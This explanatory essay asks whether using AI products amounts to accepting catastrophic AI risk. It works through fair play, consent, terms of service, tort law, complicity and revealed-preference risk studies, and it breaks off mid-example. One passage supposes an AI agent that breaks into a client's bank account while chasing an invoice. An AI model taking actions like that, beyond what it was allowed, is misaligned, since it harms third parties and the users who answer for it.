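# Does using AI products mean accepting AI's catastrophic risks? Fair play and the acceptance of benefits

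## The principle of fairness and the claim about AI users

Some people argue that anyone who uses artificial intelligence (AI) has thereby agreed to what the companies developing it are doing. In *Objection 1* (2024), written for the news outlet Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel calls this a common claim. They point out that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and conclude that the public has already agreed. A version of this argument about risk, the acceptance claim, is that people who use AI products have thereby taken on AI's catastrophic risks. A catastrophic AI risk is a chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction.

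The claim matters because developers themselves warn of such outcomes, and because most of the people exposed had no say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) described AI as a technology that its own creators admit could wipe out the species, and Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, bases much of its case on the same warnings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar concern among outside experts, 272 of whom took part in a Delphi study, which surveys a panel over several rounds. Even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective safety measures, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, and above 10% for five of them. According to the study, biases may inflate such judgments, and forecasting platforms agree with them only within an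 order of magnitude. A platform might therefore put a 10% risk at 1%, which is still a large risk to impose on people without asking them.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of releasing their systems without ever seeking the public's permission. If the acceptance claim is right, that complaint loses most of its force when users make it, because they gave permission when they opened an account.

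The argument is not very strong if it rests on consent because, as Samuel replies, consent normally has to be informed and free. A better defence, which doesn't require consent, is what philosophers call the principle of fairness, or fair play. Under this principle, those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it to the cooperators to bear a fair share of its burdens. A cooperative scheme is a joint undertaking in which people restrain themselves or make sacrifices so that the members benefit.

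### Hart's principle

The principle comes from a much older debate about why anyone should obey the law. The traditional answer was that citizens have consented to their government, but hardly any of them have. David Hume argued in 1752 that staying in the country of one's birth does not amount to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) summarises his comparison with a man who stays on a ship because he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Anyone who still thinks that citizens ought to obey needs some other ground for the duty. The encyclopedia finds a hint of one in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates, condemned to death, refuses to escape from prison. If he escaped, he would be enjoying what his fellow citizens' obedience had given him while refusing to accept the burden of obedience himself.

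The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle of fairness in a 1955 article, *Are There Any Natural Rights?* He called it "mutuality of restrictions" and distinguished it from promising and consenting. When people restrict their liberty by carrying on a joint enterprise according to rules, those who have submitted to the restrictions when required have a right, in Hart's words, to "a similar submission from those who have benefited by their submission." A. John Simmons quotes the passage in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979).

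Hart held that the right to a beneficiary's obedience belongs to the other members, who have already restricted themselves, although the rules may give officials the power to enforce it. He based this on everyone's equal right to be free. People who restrict themselves for a common purpose have less freedom than a beneficiary who does not, and asking the beneficiary to accept the same restriction makes their freedom equal again. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of course notes, points out that on this account benefiting is enough to create the duty, without any voluntary act such as making a promise.

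### Rawls's conditions

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, took the principle over in a 1964 essay, *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play*, and filled in what Hart had left open. On Rawls's definition a person has a duty to contribute when all of the following hold:

- The scheme is just and mutually beneficial.
- Its advantages arise only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
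- Cooperation demands a sacrifice from each person, or at least restricts each person's liberty.
- The benefits are free up to a point: someone who knows that the others will do their part can gain from the scheme without contributing.
- The person has accepted the benefits.

Mutual benefit is the least controversial condition. Simmons thinks Hart took it for granted, and without it the principle would allow absurd demands, such as asking people to help pay for an arrangement that leaves them worse off. The sacrifice condition is also close to Hart's account, and it explains why there is a debt: a free rider wrongs the others because they gave something up.

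Hart did not mention justice, but Rawls insisted that a scheme must be just to create obligations of fairness. Later, in *A Theory of Justice*, he compared obligations to unjust institutions with promises made under threat, which bind nobody. Simmons finds the comparison faulty because a promise made under threat fails for being involuntary, whereas someone can voluntarily accept benefits from an unjust scheme. Even the members of a criminal conspiracy can treat one another unfairly when dividing the work. Simmons keeps Rawls's thought that nobody who gets less than a fair share of the benefits should carry a full share of the burdens, and proposes that what people owe should be proportional to how much the scheme allows them to benefit. Suppose a critic shows that AI development is seriously unjust, for example because of how companies obtained their data. For Rawls, that would end any obligation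 of fairness. Simmons's view is that the obligation might survive, though the injustice would also be a reason to oppose the scheme, and a grave enough injustice could outweigh the obligation.

The last condition changed the principle most. Hart had asked only whether a person benefited, while Rawls asked whether the person *accepted* the benefits. Simmons illustrates the difference with a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and forcibly injects him with an experimental drug, which turns out to make him much stronger and more intelligent. The man has certainly benefited, but he has not accepted the benefits. As a first approximation, Simmons suggests that accepting a benefit means wanting it when it arrives, making some effort to get it, or at least not trying to avoid it.

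This is why the *use* of AI looks morally significant. On Hart's wording, a person who has never used a chatbot but whose hospital runs better because of one might already owe something, whereas on Rawls's wording it depends on what that person did. Rawls's change also weakens Robert Nozick's 1974 objection that people cannot put their neighbours in debt by conferring benefits nobody requested. However, George Klosko, the principle's leading defender today, drops the requirement of acceptance for goods that people cannot do without.

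Rawls later came to think that the principle binds fewer people than his 1964 essay had supposed. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), keeps the principle but reduces it to two conditions, that the institution is just and that the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. Ordinary citizens do not clearly meet the second condition. It is hard to say which act would bind them, or who has performed it, and Rawls concludes that there is "no political obligation, strictly speaking, for citizens generally." Most citizens instead have a natural duty to support just institutions, which applies regardless of what they have done. The principle of fairness binds people who take public office, and those who, "being better situated," have advanced their aims within the system.

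This retreat strengthens the acceptance claim in one respect and weakens it in another. An AI user can often name the day she signed up, whereas a citizen cannot name the day she accepted the benefits of the state, so in that respect the case for an obligation is stronger with AI than with the law. But if the principle binds most strongly those who have gained most from an arrangement, it applies first to the founders and investors of AI companies, and much less to someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe.

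### Free riding

Rawls's fourth condition, that the benefits are free up to a point, makes free riding possible. A free rider takes the benefits of a cooperative scheme without doing a share of the work.

In a hypothetical village, ten households share a well that saves each of them 50 hours a year of fetching water from a river. Maintaining the pump takes 90 hours of work a year, so each household contributes nine hours and comes out 41 hours ahead. If one household stops working, the other nine must work ten hours each, which leaves them 40 hours ahead, while the household that stopped is 50 hours ahead. Every household can see that it would gain by stopping as long as the others kept working, but if they all stopped, the pump would break and none of them would save any time.

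Simmons thinks the free rider's fault lies in taking advantage of people who act in good faith, not in the extra hour that each of the others has to work. If the pump needed only 81 hours a year, nine households could supply them by working nine hours each. The tenth household's absence would not add to anyone's work, but it would still seem unfair. Simmons's own example is a town that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water theirs without affecting it. A resident who secretly waters a lawn is not excused by the fact that the pressure held. For the same reason, Simmons sees no need for Rawls's second condition, that the benefits arise only if nearly everyone cooperates.

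A single user's account very probably makes no difference to how fast AI develops or how dangerous it becomes. But if Simmons is right, a user cannot rebut the acceptance claim by pointing this out, because the dispute is about fairness.

The households could also lock the pump and give keys only to those who work. The water would then be an excludable good, one that some people can have while others go without. A subscription is a standard example. If the ten households had built an embankment against floods instead, they could not have excluded anyone, because an embankment that protects nine houses on a low street also protects the tenth. That makes it a public good, one that reaches everyone in a community once it exists, as clean air and national defence do.

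Acceptance is easiest to establish with excludable goods, because a person who turns a key has plainly chosen to have the water. But the cooperators hardly need the principle of fairness to prevent free riding in such cases, since they can simply keep the keys. Free riding is hardest to prevent with public goods, where it is also hardest to say that anyone has accepted the benefit. A chatbot account is an excludable good, since the company can close it. Some of what people hope for from AI, such as the end of a disease, would be more like the embankment, which benefits everyone whether or not they accept it.

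### How fairness differs from consent

Consent is deliberate, and according to Simmons, someone who does not understand the moral consequences of consenting has not really consented. Accepting a benefit also takes an intention, but only the intention to have the benefit. A person can accept a benefit without considering what she might owe for it, and so can acquire an obligation without trying to and without knowing it.

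Suppose a new family buys one of the ten houses. They see their neighbours working on the pump at weekends, and they draw water every day for a year. Nobody asks them to sign anything, and it never occurs to them that they should help. When the neighbours finally complain, the family can truthfully say that they never agreed to a rota. But that doesn't answer the neighbours' complaint, which is that the family has been living off other people's work.

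The family, though, knew that the water came from their neighbours' efforts and had only failed to draw the moral conclusion. If they had believed that a water company supplied it and that their taxes paid the bill, calling them free riders would be much less natural. In a 1979 book summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons came to a similar view of public goods, allowing that people can owe a share for them if they think the benefits worth the contribution and know that a cooperative scheme provides them. So ignorance is much less of an excuse under the principle of fairness than under consent, but the principle still implies that people owe nothing for arrangements they had no idea existed.

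Simmons considers an objection that a follower of Nozick might raise, that the principle of fairness adds nothing to consent. The principle should not bind every bystander who happens to benefit, so it must apply only to participants. But to become a participant, a person has to do something that amounts to agreeing to do her part, so everyone the principle binds has already consented. Simmons answers that accepting the benefits is enough to make someone a participant, with no further undertaking needed. The family at the well supports this answer, since they took part in the scheme every day by drawing water but never undertook to do anything in return.

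The theologian John Courtney Murray raised an earlier doubt from nearly the opposite side in *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, a reply to the 1964 essay. He observed that Rawls had based the duty to obey the law on the voluntary choice to accept the benefits of social cooperation and on the intention to go on accepting them. Murray was not sure that this could account for the full sense of the word "obligation," and thought that some element of necessity was missing. Part of the answer is that the obligation does not rest on the choice alone. *Political obligation* (2014), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, explains that the moral basis of the principle is still Hart's mutuality of restrictions. The sacrifices of the others create the claim, and accepting the benefits determines whom they hold it against.

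The strongest version of the acceptance claim, based on the principle of fairness, starts from the premise that AI development is a joint undertaking in which many people bear burdens. It holds that users have willingly taken the benefits and that the risk of catastrophe is one of the burdens. A user who keeps the benefits but objects to the risk is therefore like the household that draws water but skips its nine hours. The argument applies even if she never agreed to anything or thought about the matter, so it doesn't have to treat signing up for a product as consent to the risk.

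Each step of that argument is open to question. Which risks could a user have accepted, those of one product or those of the whole effort to build ever more powerful AI? What does using a product show about a person's willingness to run a risk? Do AI companies and their users form a cooperative scheme? Did users seek the benefits, or did others impose them, and does that matter if nobody can do without them? Can exposure to catastrophe be anyone's fair share of a burden? Even if the argument succeeded, what would it imply for people who never use AI?

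## What a user could be said to have taken on

The acceptance claim runs together four conclusions about people who use AI:

- They have consented to the risk, so developers do not wrong them by exposing them to it.
- They owe a share of some burden, because they have benefited from other people's efforts.
- They have lost the right to complain about the risk, or to receive compensation if the harm occurs.
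- They share responsibility for endangering other people.

Each of these can be true while the other three are false. Suppose Ruth, a freelance translator who pays $20 a month for a chatbot, also volunteers to test an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, before its release. The developer warns her that the agent may wipe her computer and promises in writing to pay for any damage. Ruth has consented to that risk. But she keeps her right to compensation, she owes the developer nothing because she is doing it a favour, and she has put nobody else in danger.

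Now suppose Ruth declines the test but relies every day on a free glossary that other translators correct in their spare time. She has never corrected an entry herself, so under the principle of fairness she may owe them a few hours' work. But she hasn't agreed to run any risk, she could still complain if one of them sabotaged the glossary, and she has endangered nobody.

A user can also lose the right to complain without taking on anything else. If the chatbot company leaks Ruth's bank details, and she accepts a $2,000 settlement and signs a release, she can't claim more later. That doesn't mean she agreed to the leak, owes anyone anything, or has endangered anyone. Responsibility for a danger can also arise alone. If Ruth lends her account to an acquaintance who she suspects wants to attack a foreign hospital's computers, she shares responsibility for the danger to the patients. But she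 runs no risk herself that she could have consented to, gains nothing she could owe for, and gives up no claim of her own.

The principle of fairness supports only the conclusion about burdens. Even if the argument succeeded, Ruth might owe money or effort without having agreed to let anyone endanger her. The other conclusions need separate arguments, based on consent, the law of injuries, and the way subscriptions pay for research.

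### Consent

Samuel's 2024 article gives three replies to the argument that "our use is our consent." First, much of the public does not know about AI's downsides. Samuel's example is its energy use, which has led Google and Microsoft to go back on their climate pledges. Second, people adopt technology under pressure. Samuel is on the social network X only because it seems important for a journalist's job. Third, agreeing to use a particular AI system is not agreeing to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Samuel describes as a general-purpose reasoning machine that outstrips humans.

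The reply that users don't know about the risks has weakened since 2024. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, describes that week as the one in which someone pulled the fire alarm on AI. Users can be informed about this without knowing how a neural network works, just as patients can be informed about a treatment without knowing pharmacology. They need to know roughly what could happen and how likely it is. The likelihood is harder to know because expert estimates differ so much, but people can consent to risks of uncertain size, as volunteers in early drug trials do.

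Some people dismissed Coxon's warning as a publicity stunt, according to Solnit, and many distrust anything the industry's leaders tell them. A user who takes the warnings for marketing has the information but doesn't believe it, so it is debatable whether they could validly consent. A patient who dismisses a surgeon's warning has still consented to the operation, but the surgeon described the danger and asked for a decision. AI companies, as Truthdig complains, never asked users for one.

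Pressure is a matter of degree. Most people work because they need the money, yet their employment contracts still bind them, so the fear of falling behind colleagues can't by itself cancel consent. Pressure matters more when someone would lose her livelihood by refusing. If Ruth's agency sets deadlines that nobody can meet without a chatbot, she has little freedom to refuse one. Her brother, who uses the same chatbot to plan holidays, is under no pressure. So Samuel's second reply works only for some users.

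The distinction between a tool and the larger project needs some revision. Samuel contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which developers build for a specific task such as translation, but today's chatbots handle many kinds of task. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover code, images, voice conversations, health care, finance and agents that spend the user's money. A subscriber can hardly claim that she agreed to use only a narrow tool. She can still say that she agreed to use an existing system, and that its dangers differ from those of the more powerful systems the company will build next. Similarly, if a company sells satellite internet and spends the profits on testing rockets, its customers have not agreed to let it fly the rockets over their houses, even if they know where their money goes.

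*AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay published by Harvard's Ash Center, observed that the leading laboratories and technology companies pursue AGI as an explicit mission. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, states the company's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity." So a user who reads the contract learns about the company's pursuit of AGI, but the company has not asked permission for it just by describing it.

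Samuel's points about ignorance and pressure do not apply to every user. Suppose Ruth has read the expert surveys, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, could easily work without it, and considers the gamble worthwhile. If she tells the developers so, she has consented to her own exposure about as fully as anyone could. But she consented by telling them this, not by using their product. Her brother might know just as much and use the same chatbot because it is handy, yet think the gamble monstrous. Both have accounts, but only Ruth has consented, so having an account does not amount to consent.

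A further difficulty, even for Ruth, is that users can't withdraw from the risk. Meg Leta Jones, a communication professor quoted in Dazed's *Are we in a tech consent crisis*, says consent has to be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable." Ruth can cancel her subscription, but she will still be exposed to a catastrophe, as she was before she signed up. Consent usually matters because it changes what others may do. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on a patient who refuses. Much like Hume's passenger on the ship, Ruth was never offered a way to stay out of the danger, so she can't have given one up by opening an account.

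A defender of the acceptance claim could answer that people often consent by what they do. A boxer who climbs into the ring agrees to take punches without saying a word, because everybody knows what climbing into the ring means. If opening an AI account has any such settled meaning, the obvious place to look for it is the contract that comes with the account.

### What users agree to in the terms of service

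OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat use of their products as agreement to their terms. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) extends this to people who have not signed in, though Google concedes there that "it's tempting to skip these Terms of Service."

Under OpenAI's terms, users agree to use the system's outputs at their "sole risk." Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply the same condition to the whole service and to any actions the AI takes for the user. Google offers its services "as is," without warranties. All three companies also limit how much they will pay if something goes wrong.

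| Company | Most it will pay a user | Who covers the company's costs if a user's activity harms others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100, or the last 12 months' fees if higher | Business users |
| Anthropic | $100, or the last six months' fees if higher | All users, including individuals |
| Google | $200, or the last 12 months' fees if higher | Business users, if they broke the law or the terms |

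Paying $20 a month, Ruth could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. These sums suit the problems the companies describe, such as inaccurate or offensive answers, actions that go wrong, lost data and interrupted service. The warranty and liability clauses in the three contracts don't mention mass death, loss of human control or extinction.

A lawyer might try to stretch Anthropic's wording to cover catastrophic risks. The company excludes liability for damage "in any way related to" its services, even if the damage was foreseeable and resulted from negligence. It may also train new models on users' conversations unless they opt out, so one could argue that a disaster caused by a later model was related to the service. But even then the clause would settle only who pays. It would not mean that users had permitted the harm, just as a restaurant that limits its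 liability for lost coats to $100 does not have its guests' permission to lose them.

Courts may not enforce even that much. California law governs the OpenAI and Google contracts. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign, because the public needs hospitals and patients cannot bargain over the terms. Google's limits on liability do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, a lawyer interprets OpenAI's restrictions on professional advice as an attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to users, but the article leaves open whether this would work as a defence.

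OpenAI's users also agree to take disputes to arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they waive jury trials and class actions. Once arbitration is over, they may still ask a court for an order that protects the public, so they keep at least one way to challenge a public danger.

The contracts deal with harm to other people mainly by setting out who pays for it. Anthropic's individual users promise to cover the company's losses from claims connected with their use, while OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what its agents, called dots, do on their behalf. Users must supervise the agents as closely as the task and its possible consequences require. If Ruth tells an agent to chase an unpaid invoice and it breaks into a client's bank account, she may be responsible. She took on that risk by using AI, but it comes from her own use of one product.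 The client has agreed to nothing, and a contract binds only the people who enter into it.

### The right to complain

Tort law, which decides when people must compensate those they injure, has a defence called assumption of risk. Someone who knows about a danger and voluntarily faces it may receive less compensation, or none. Agreement to the risk can be explicit, as when a skydiver signs a waiver, or implied, as when a footballer plays a match knowing that collisions are part of the game. Many American states no longer let implied assumption of risk defeat a claim completely if the defendant was careless. Their courts treat the claimant's choice as a share of the fault and reduce the damages.

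In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a young man sued after he broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that made riders fall over. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, ruled against him because anyone could see what the ride did to people. "The timorous may stay at home," Cardozo wrote. But people who stay away from AI products are no safer from catastrophic AI risk, and it is hard to see how a person can assume a risk that she would face whatever she did.

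Another rule comes closer to the acceptance claim because it mentions benefits. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, imposes strict liability on people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. They must pay for the physical harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Section 24 lifts strict liability when the victim was injured as a result of touching or approaching the dangerous thing to gain some benefit from doing so. A tourist injured after paying to stand close to a rocket launch would have to prove that the company was careless, but a farmer hit by debris five miles away would not.

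The exception removes only strict liability, so the tourist can still sue for negligence. It also requires the injury to result from the contact or closeness that the victim sought. The satellite internet customer benefits from the rocket company, but if a rocket fell on her house, her being a customer would not be the cause. Ruth would be in the same position if a pathogen designed with AI reached her town. The exception might apply to her if she had connected an AI agent to her heating and the agent had set fire to the house.

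It is unsettled whether AI development would count as abnormally dangerous. Under Section 20 of the Restatement, an activity qualifies only if it poses a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Using AI is common, but only a handful of companies build the most powerful systems.

One American judge has asked whether people who enjoyed an industry's products may blame it for the damage. Oakland and San Francisco had sued five oil companies over the costs of adapting to rising seas, in *The People of the State of California v. BP P.L.C. et al*, usually known as *City of Oakland v. BP*. Public nuisance law requires courts to weigh the gravity of a harm against the usefulness of the conduct that causes it. Judge William Alsup (2018) accepted that fossil fuels cause global warming but pointed out that they had also made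 modern progress possible, to everyone's benefit. He asked whether it would "really be fair to now ignore our own responsibility" and blame those who had "supplied what we demanded". *Federal Judge Dismisses California Cities' Climate Lawsuit*, an approving report from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, quotes the passage at length.

Alsup dismissed the case on other grounds. As the lawyer Seth Jaffe (2018) explains, the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common-law claims over emissions in the United States, and ruling on the companies' sales abroad would have extended the law too far beyond the country's borders. Alsup ended the order, as quoted in LSU Law's *Judge dismisses City of Oakland climate case based on nuisance* (2018), by leaving the solution to the legislative and executive branches. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated the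 dismissal. It held that the cities' claim under California law did not raise the kind of federal question that Alsup had relied on to keep the case in federal court, and the suit later went back to the state courts. The judges did not rule on whether beneficiaries may complain, so Alsup's question has little value as precedent.

The argument also has several weaknesses when applied to AI users. "All of us have benefited" is closer to Hart's test than to Rawls's, and would count against someone who had never bought a litre of petrol. Drivers cause some of the harm themselves by burning the fuel, while Ruth's translations do not make any future AI system harder to control. And Alsup was discussing who should be liable for a danger that had built up over more than a century, but a person who is grateful for a product can still ask its makers to stop adding to the danger.

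The moral version of Alsup's question is about hypocrisy. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) that people can lose their standing to condemn a wrong if they have done something similar or are involved in it. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft an essay calling AI companies reckless is open to this objection. But a person who lacks the standing to condemn can still be entitled to protection. A smoker may be badly placed to lecture a tobacco company about health, but she is still entitled to object if the company puts asbestos in the filters.

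These questions may soon come up in an AI case. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and challenge practices including the development of AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Like many critics of the industry, they quote its executives' warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on 13 November that no defendant had yet filed a response, so by then none had argued in the case that users had accepted the danger by enjoying the products.

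Such a defence would fit the case badly. Assumption of risk mostly applies when an injured person seeks damages, and the plaintiffs here are organisations that want to prevent future harm. AI's benefits could still matter, because some California courts decide whether a business practice is unfair by weighing its usefulness against its harm, much as Alsup did. A court using that test would consider how much good AI does overall and wouldn't need to ask who had agreed to it.

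Users' interests have already come up in another lawsuit as a reason for building AI faster. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit filed in September that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Some subscribers may well want faster progress, but wanting a better product does not mean giving up their claims if its development injures them. Airline passengers who want cheaper flights can still sue if the airline saves money on maintenance and the plane crashes.

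### Sharing responsibility for the danger

Subscriptions pay for the computers that answer subscribers' questions, but they also help to fund the next models and persuade investors that there is a market for them. Many users also contribute their conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic may use to improve their systems unless the user opts out. If companies wrongfully endanger people by developing ever more powerful AI, those who knowingly pay for that development seem to share some of the responsibility. This argument doesn't require users to have consented to anything. It is weaker for people with free accounts, who may cost a company more than they bring in, although they still add to its user numbers.

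The usual reply is that one subscription changes almost nothing. A developer with 100 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, as Ruth does, would earn $24 billion a year from them. If she cancelled, it would lose a hundred-millionth of that income, and its research would very probably go on as before.

Derek Parfit criticised this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that even a tiny chance of affecting an outcome can matter a great deal when the outcome affects enough people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year of the developer's subscription income raises the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and an equal share for each of the 100 million subscribers is

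0.01 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.8 expected deaths.

Few people would call that negligible. But the one percentage point is invented, and the result changes in proportion to it. If investors would replace 99% of any lost income, cancelling would avert only 0.008 expected deaths. If the company's models also save lives, for instance by speeding up drug discovery, Ruth deserves credit for a share of the lives saved. The estimate is too uncertain to show that she has done anything wrong, but it does undermine the reply that one subscription is too small to matter.

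Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if the result would have been the same without them. Simmons makes a similar point about fairness with the resident who secretly waters a lawn. Kutz's principle plausibly covers an AI company's engineers and many of its investors, who mean to advance its project, but it is much less clear that it covers customers. Ruth intends to translate a document. She may know that her money supports research on more powerful systems, but she can know this without joining in the research or wanting it to succeed.

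Even if a user is partly to blame for the risk, it doesn't follow that she has agreed to bear it, because someone can be responsible for helping to harm others without consenting to be harmed herself. Someone who buys cloth from a dye works that she knows pollutes a river may share responsibility for harm to the people who drink from it downstream. But buying the cloth doesn't give the owner permission to poison her, even if she drinks from the river too.

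Sharing the blame for a danger also gives a person a reason to reduce it, which consenting to a risk to herself does not. Ruth could cancel her subscription, move to a more careful developer, or support regulation that would make her chatbot slower and more expensive. So if users are complicit, that is a good reason to make AI development safer and a poor reason to tell users to put up with the danger.

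An AI company would gain little by pointing to its customers' complicity. Customers can be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong, so the company would first have to admit its own wrongdoing. Ruth could in principle have consented to her own exposure to the risk while sharing responsibility for exposing other people. But if those people had also validly consented, exposing them would not wrong them, so she could not be complicit in wronging them.

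## What use shows about willingness to run a risk

Even if opening an account is not consent, it could still be evidence of what a person thinks. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from people's choices. On this reasoning, people who keep using a technology they know to be dangerous must find the danger acceptable given the benefits. This would considerably strengthen the acceptance claim, because a developer could admit that users never agreed to the risk and still maintain that, judging by their behaviour, they don't much mind it. The inference would also help to show that users take AI's benefits willingly and knowingly.

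### Starr's accident statistics

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt to measure accepted risk from behaviour in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (*Science*, 1969). He wanted a criterion that governments could use when deciding about large technologies. He assumed that national accident records show a consistent pattern in the deaths people tolerate, and that the pattern lasts long enough to help predict what they will tolerate in future.

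For each activity, Starr compared the number of deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of the benefit in dollars. When people chose an activity for themselves, as with skiing, he measured the benefit by what they spent on it. When somebody else largely controlled the danger, as with electric power, he estimated how much the activity added to people's incomes. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his main conclusions before testing them:

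- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk is crudely proportional to the third power of the benefit, so people would run eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

The gap between voluntary and involuntary risks is already a problem for the acceptance claim. People choose to buy electricity, yet Starr counted its risks as involuntary because customers don't decide how a utility runs its power stations. AI subscribers are in much the same position with catastrophic risks. By Starr's figures, they would tolerate only about a thousandth of the risk they would accept when skiing for the same benefit.

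The figures are unreliable, though. Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that the accepted risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones, instead of by eight for both. The two curves also cross, so the ratio between them is not fixed at 1,000 or any other number.

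Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on only four points. He placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily, because earthquakes and floods have no benefit to measure. Another point was electric power, whose benefit he put at about $1,000 per person a year. Otway and Cohen show that a different and equally reasonable method gives about $100. If accepted risk really rose with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the entire gap Starr reported.

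Starr also drew on miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. Otway and Cohen object that most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work. When they subtracted $2 an hour for that work, the cubic relation disappeared and the extra pay for danger rose roughly in line with the danger. The extra pay is some evidence of what risk miners will accept, because a mine owner has to offer it or they can leave for a safer mine. An AI company doesn't have to offer its subscribers anything for the risk of extinction, since they can't escape that risk by leaving.

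A more general weakness of accident records is that they count deaths without recording what people believed about the danger beforehand. A *Note on Starr's analysis*, kept among the papers of the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, raises the same doubt about what people knew, and adds that some activities have "thrill values," so part of their benefit comes from the danger itself. Extinction has no such record. Society may settle on a tolerable number of car crashes through decades of trial and error, but it can't learn that way how much risk of extinction it is willing to run.

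### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues tried the obvious alternative of asking people what they thought of the risks around them. Their 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. They rated 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, cars, handguns and nuclear power. One group judged the benefits to society while ignoring the risks, and the other judged the risk of death while ignoring the benefits.

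Everyone then decided whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safe enough that it could be riskier, and by how many times the risk should change. The instructions explained that the ideal risk is zero but that the acceptable level is one that is "good enough," where more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that in the 1978 study, half of the judgments were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its current risk was appropriate, and 10% that it could be riskier.

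Most participants presumably drove cars and used electricity, so they were living with many of the risks they rated too high. If Starr's approach were right, riskier activities should also be more beneficial, because society would have tolerated high risks only in return for high benefits. Fischhoff and his colleagues found little relation between risk and benefit. They found a modest relation only when they replaced the current risks with the levels participants said would be acceptable. So the participants did think, as Starr supposed, that greater benefits justify greater risks, but they did not think existing risks reflected this.

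A defender of Starr could reply that people give up nothing when they ask for more safety in a questionnaire, whereas driving to work is a real choice. The instructions were meant to address this by reminding respondents that safety requires sacrifices, but nobody had to make any. The sample was also small and, by the researchers' own description, liberal and environmentally minded.

The results changed when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in August 2013 with a more varied group of Americans. After removing people who had not read the instructions, they had 75 participants, who made 2,250 judgments.

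| Judgment of the current risk | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |

Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is most likely because many of these activities had become safer. The relation between benefit and acceptable risk also disappeared, but some of the results for individual activities are hard to believe. On average, participants who had first rated the risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, yet found handguns, which they rated the riskiest item, almost safe enough already. The overall percentages are probably a better guide, and they suggest that people accept most of the familiar risks they live with but don't accept a substantial minority of them. We can't tell whether AI's risks belong to that minority just from the fact that people live with them.

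### Risks that quitting does not reduce

Most of the activities on that list have a feature that catastrophic AI risk lacks, which is that people can lower their own risk considerably by giving them up. Suppose that Omar rides a motorcycle and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a crash each year. He would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, which implies that he values his life at $10 million. The danger of riding then costs him the equivalent of

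0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000 a year.

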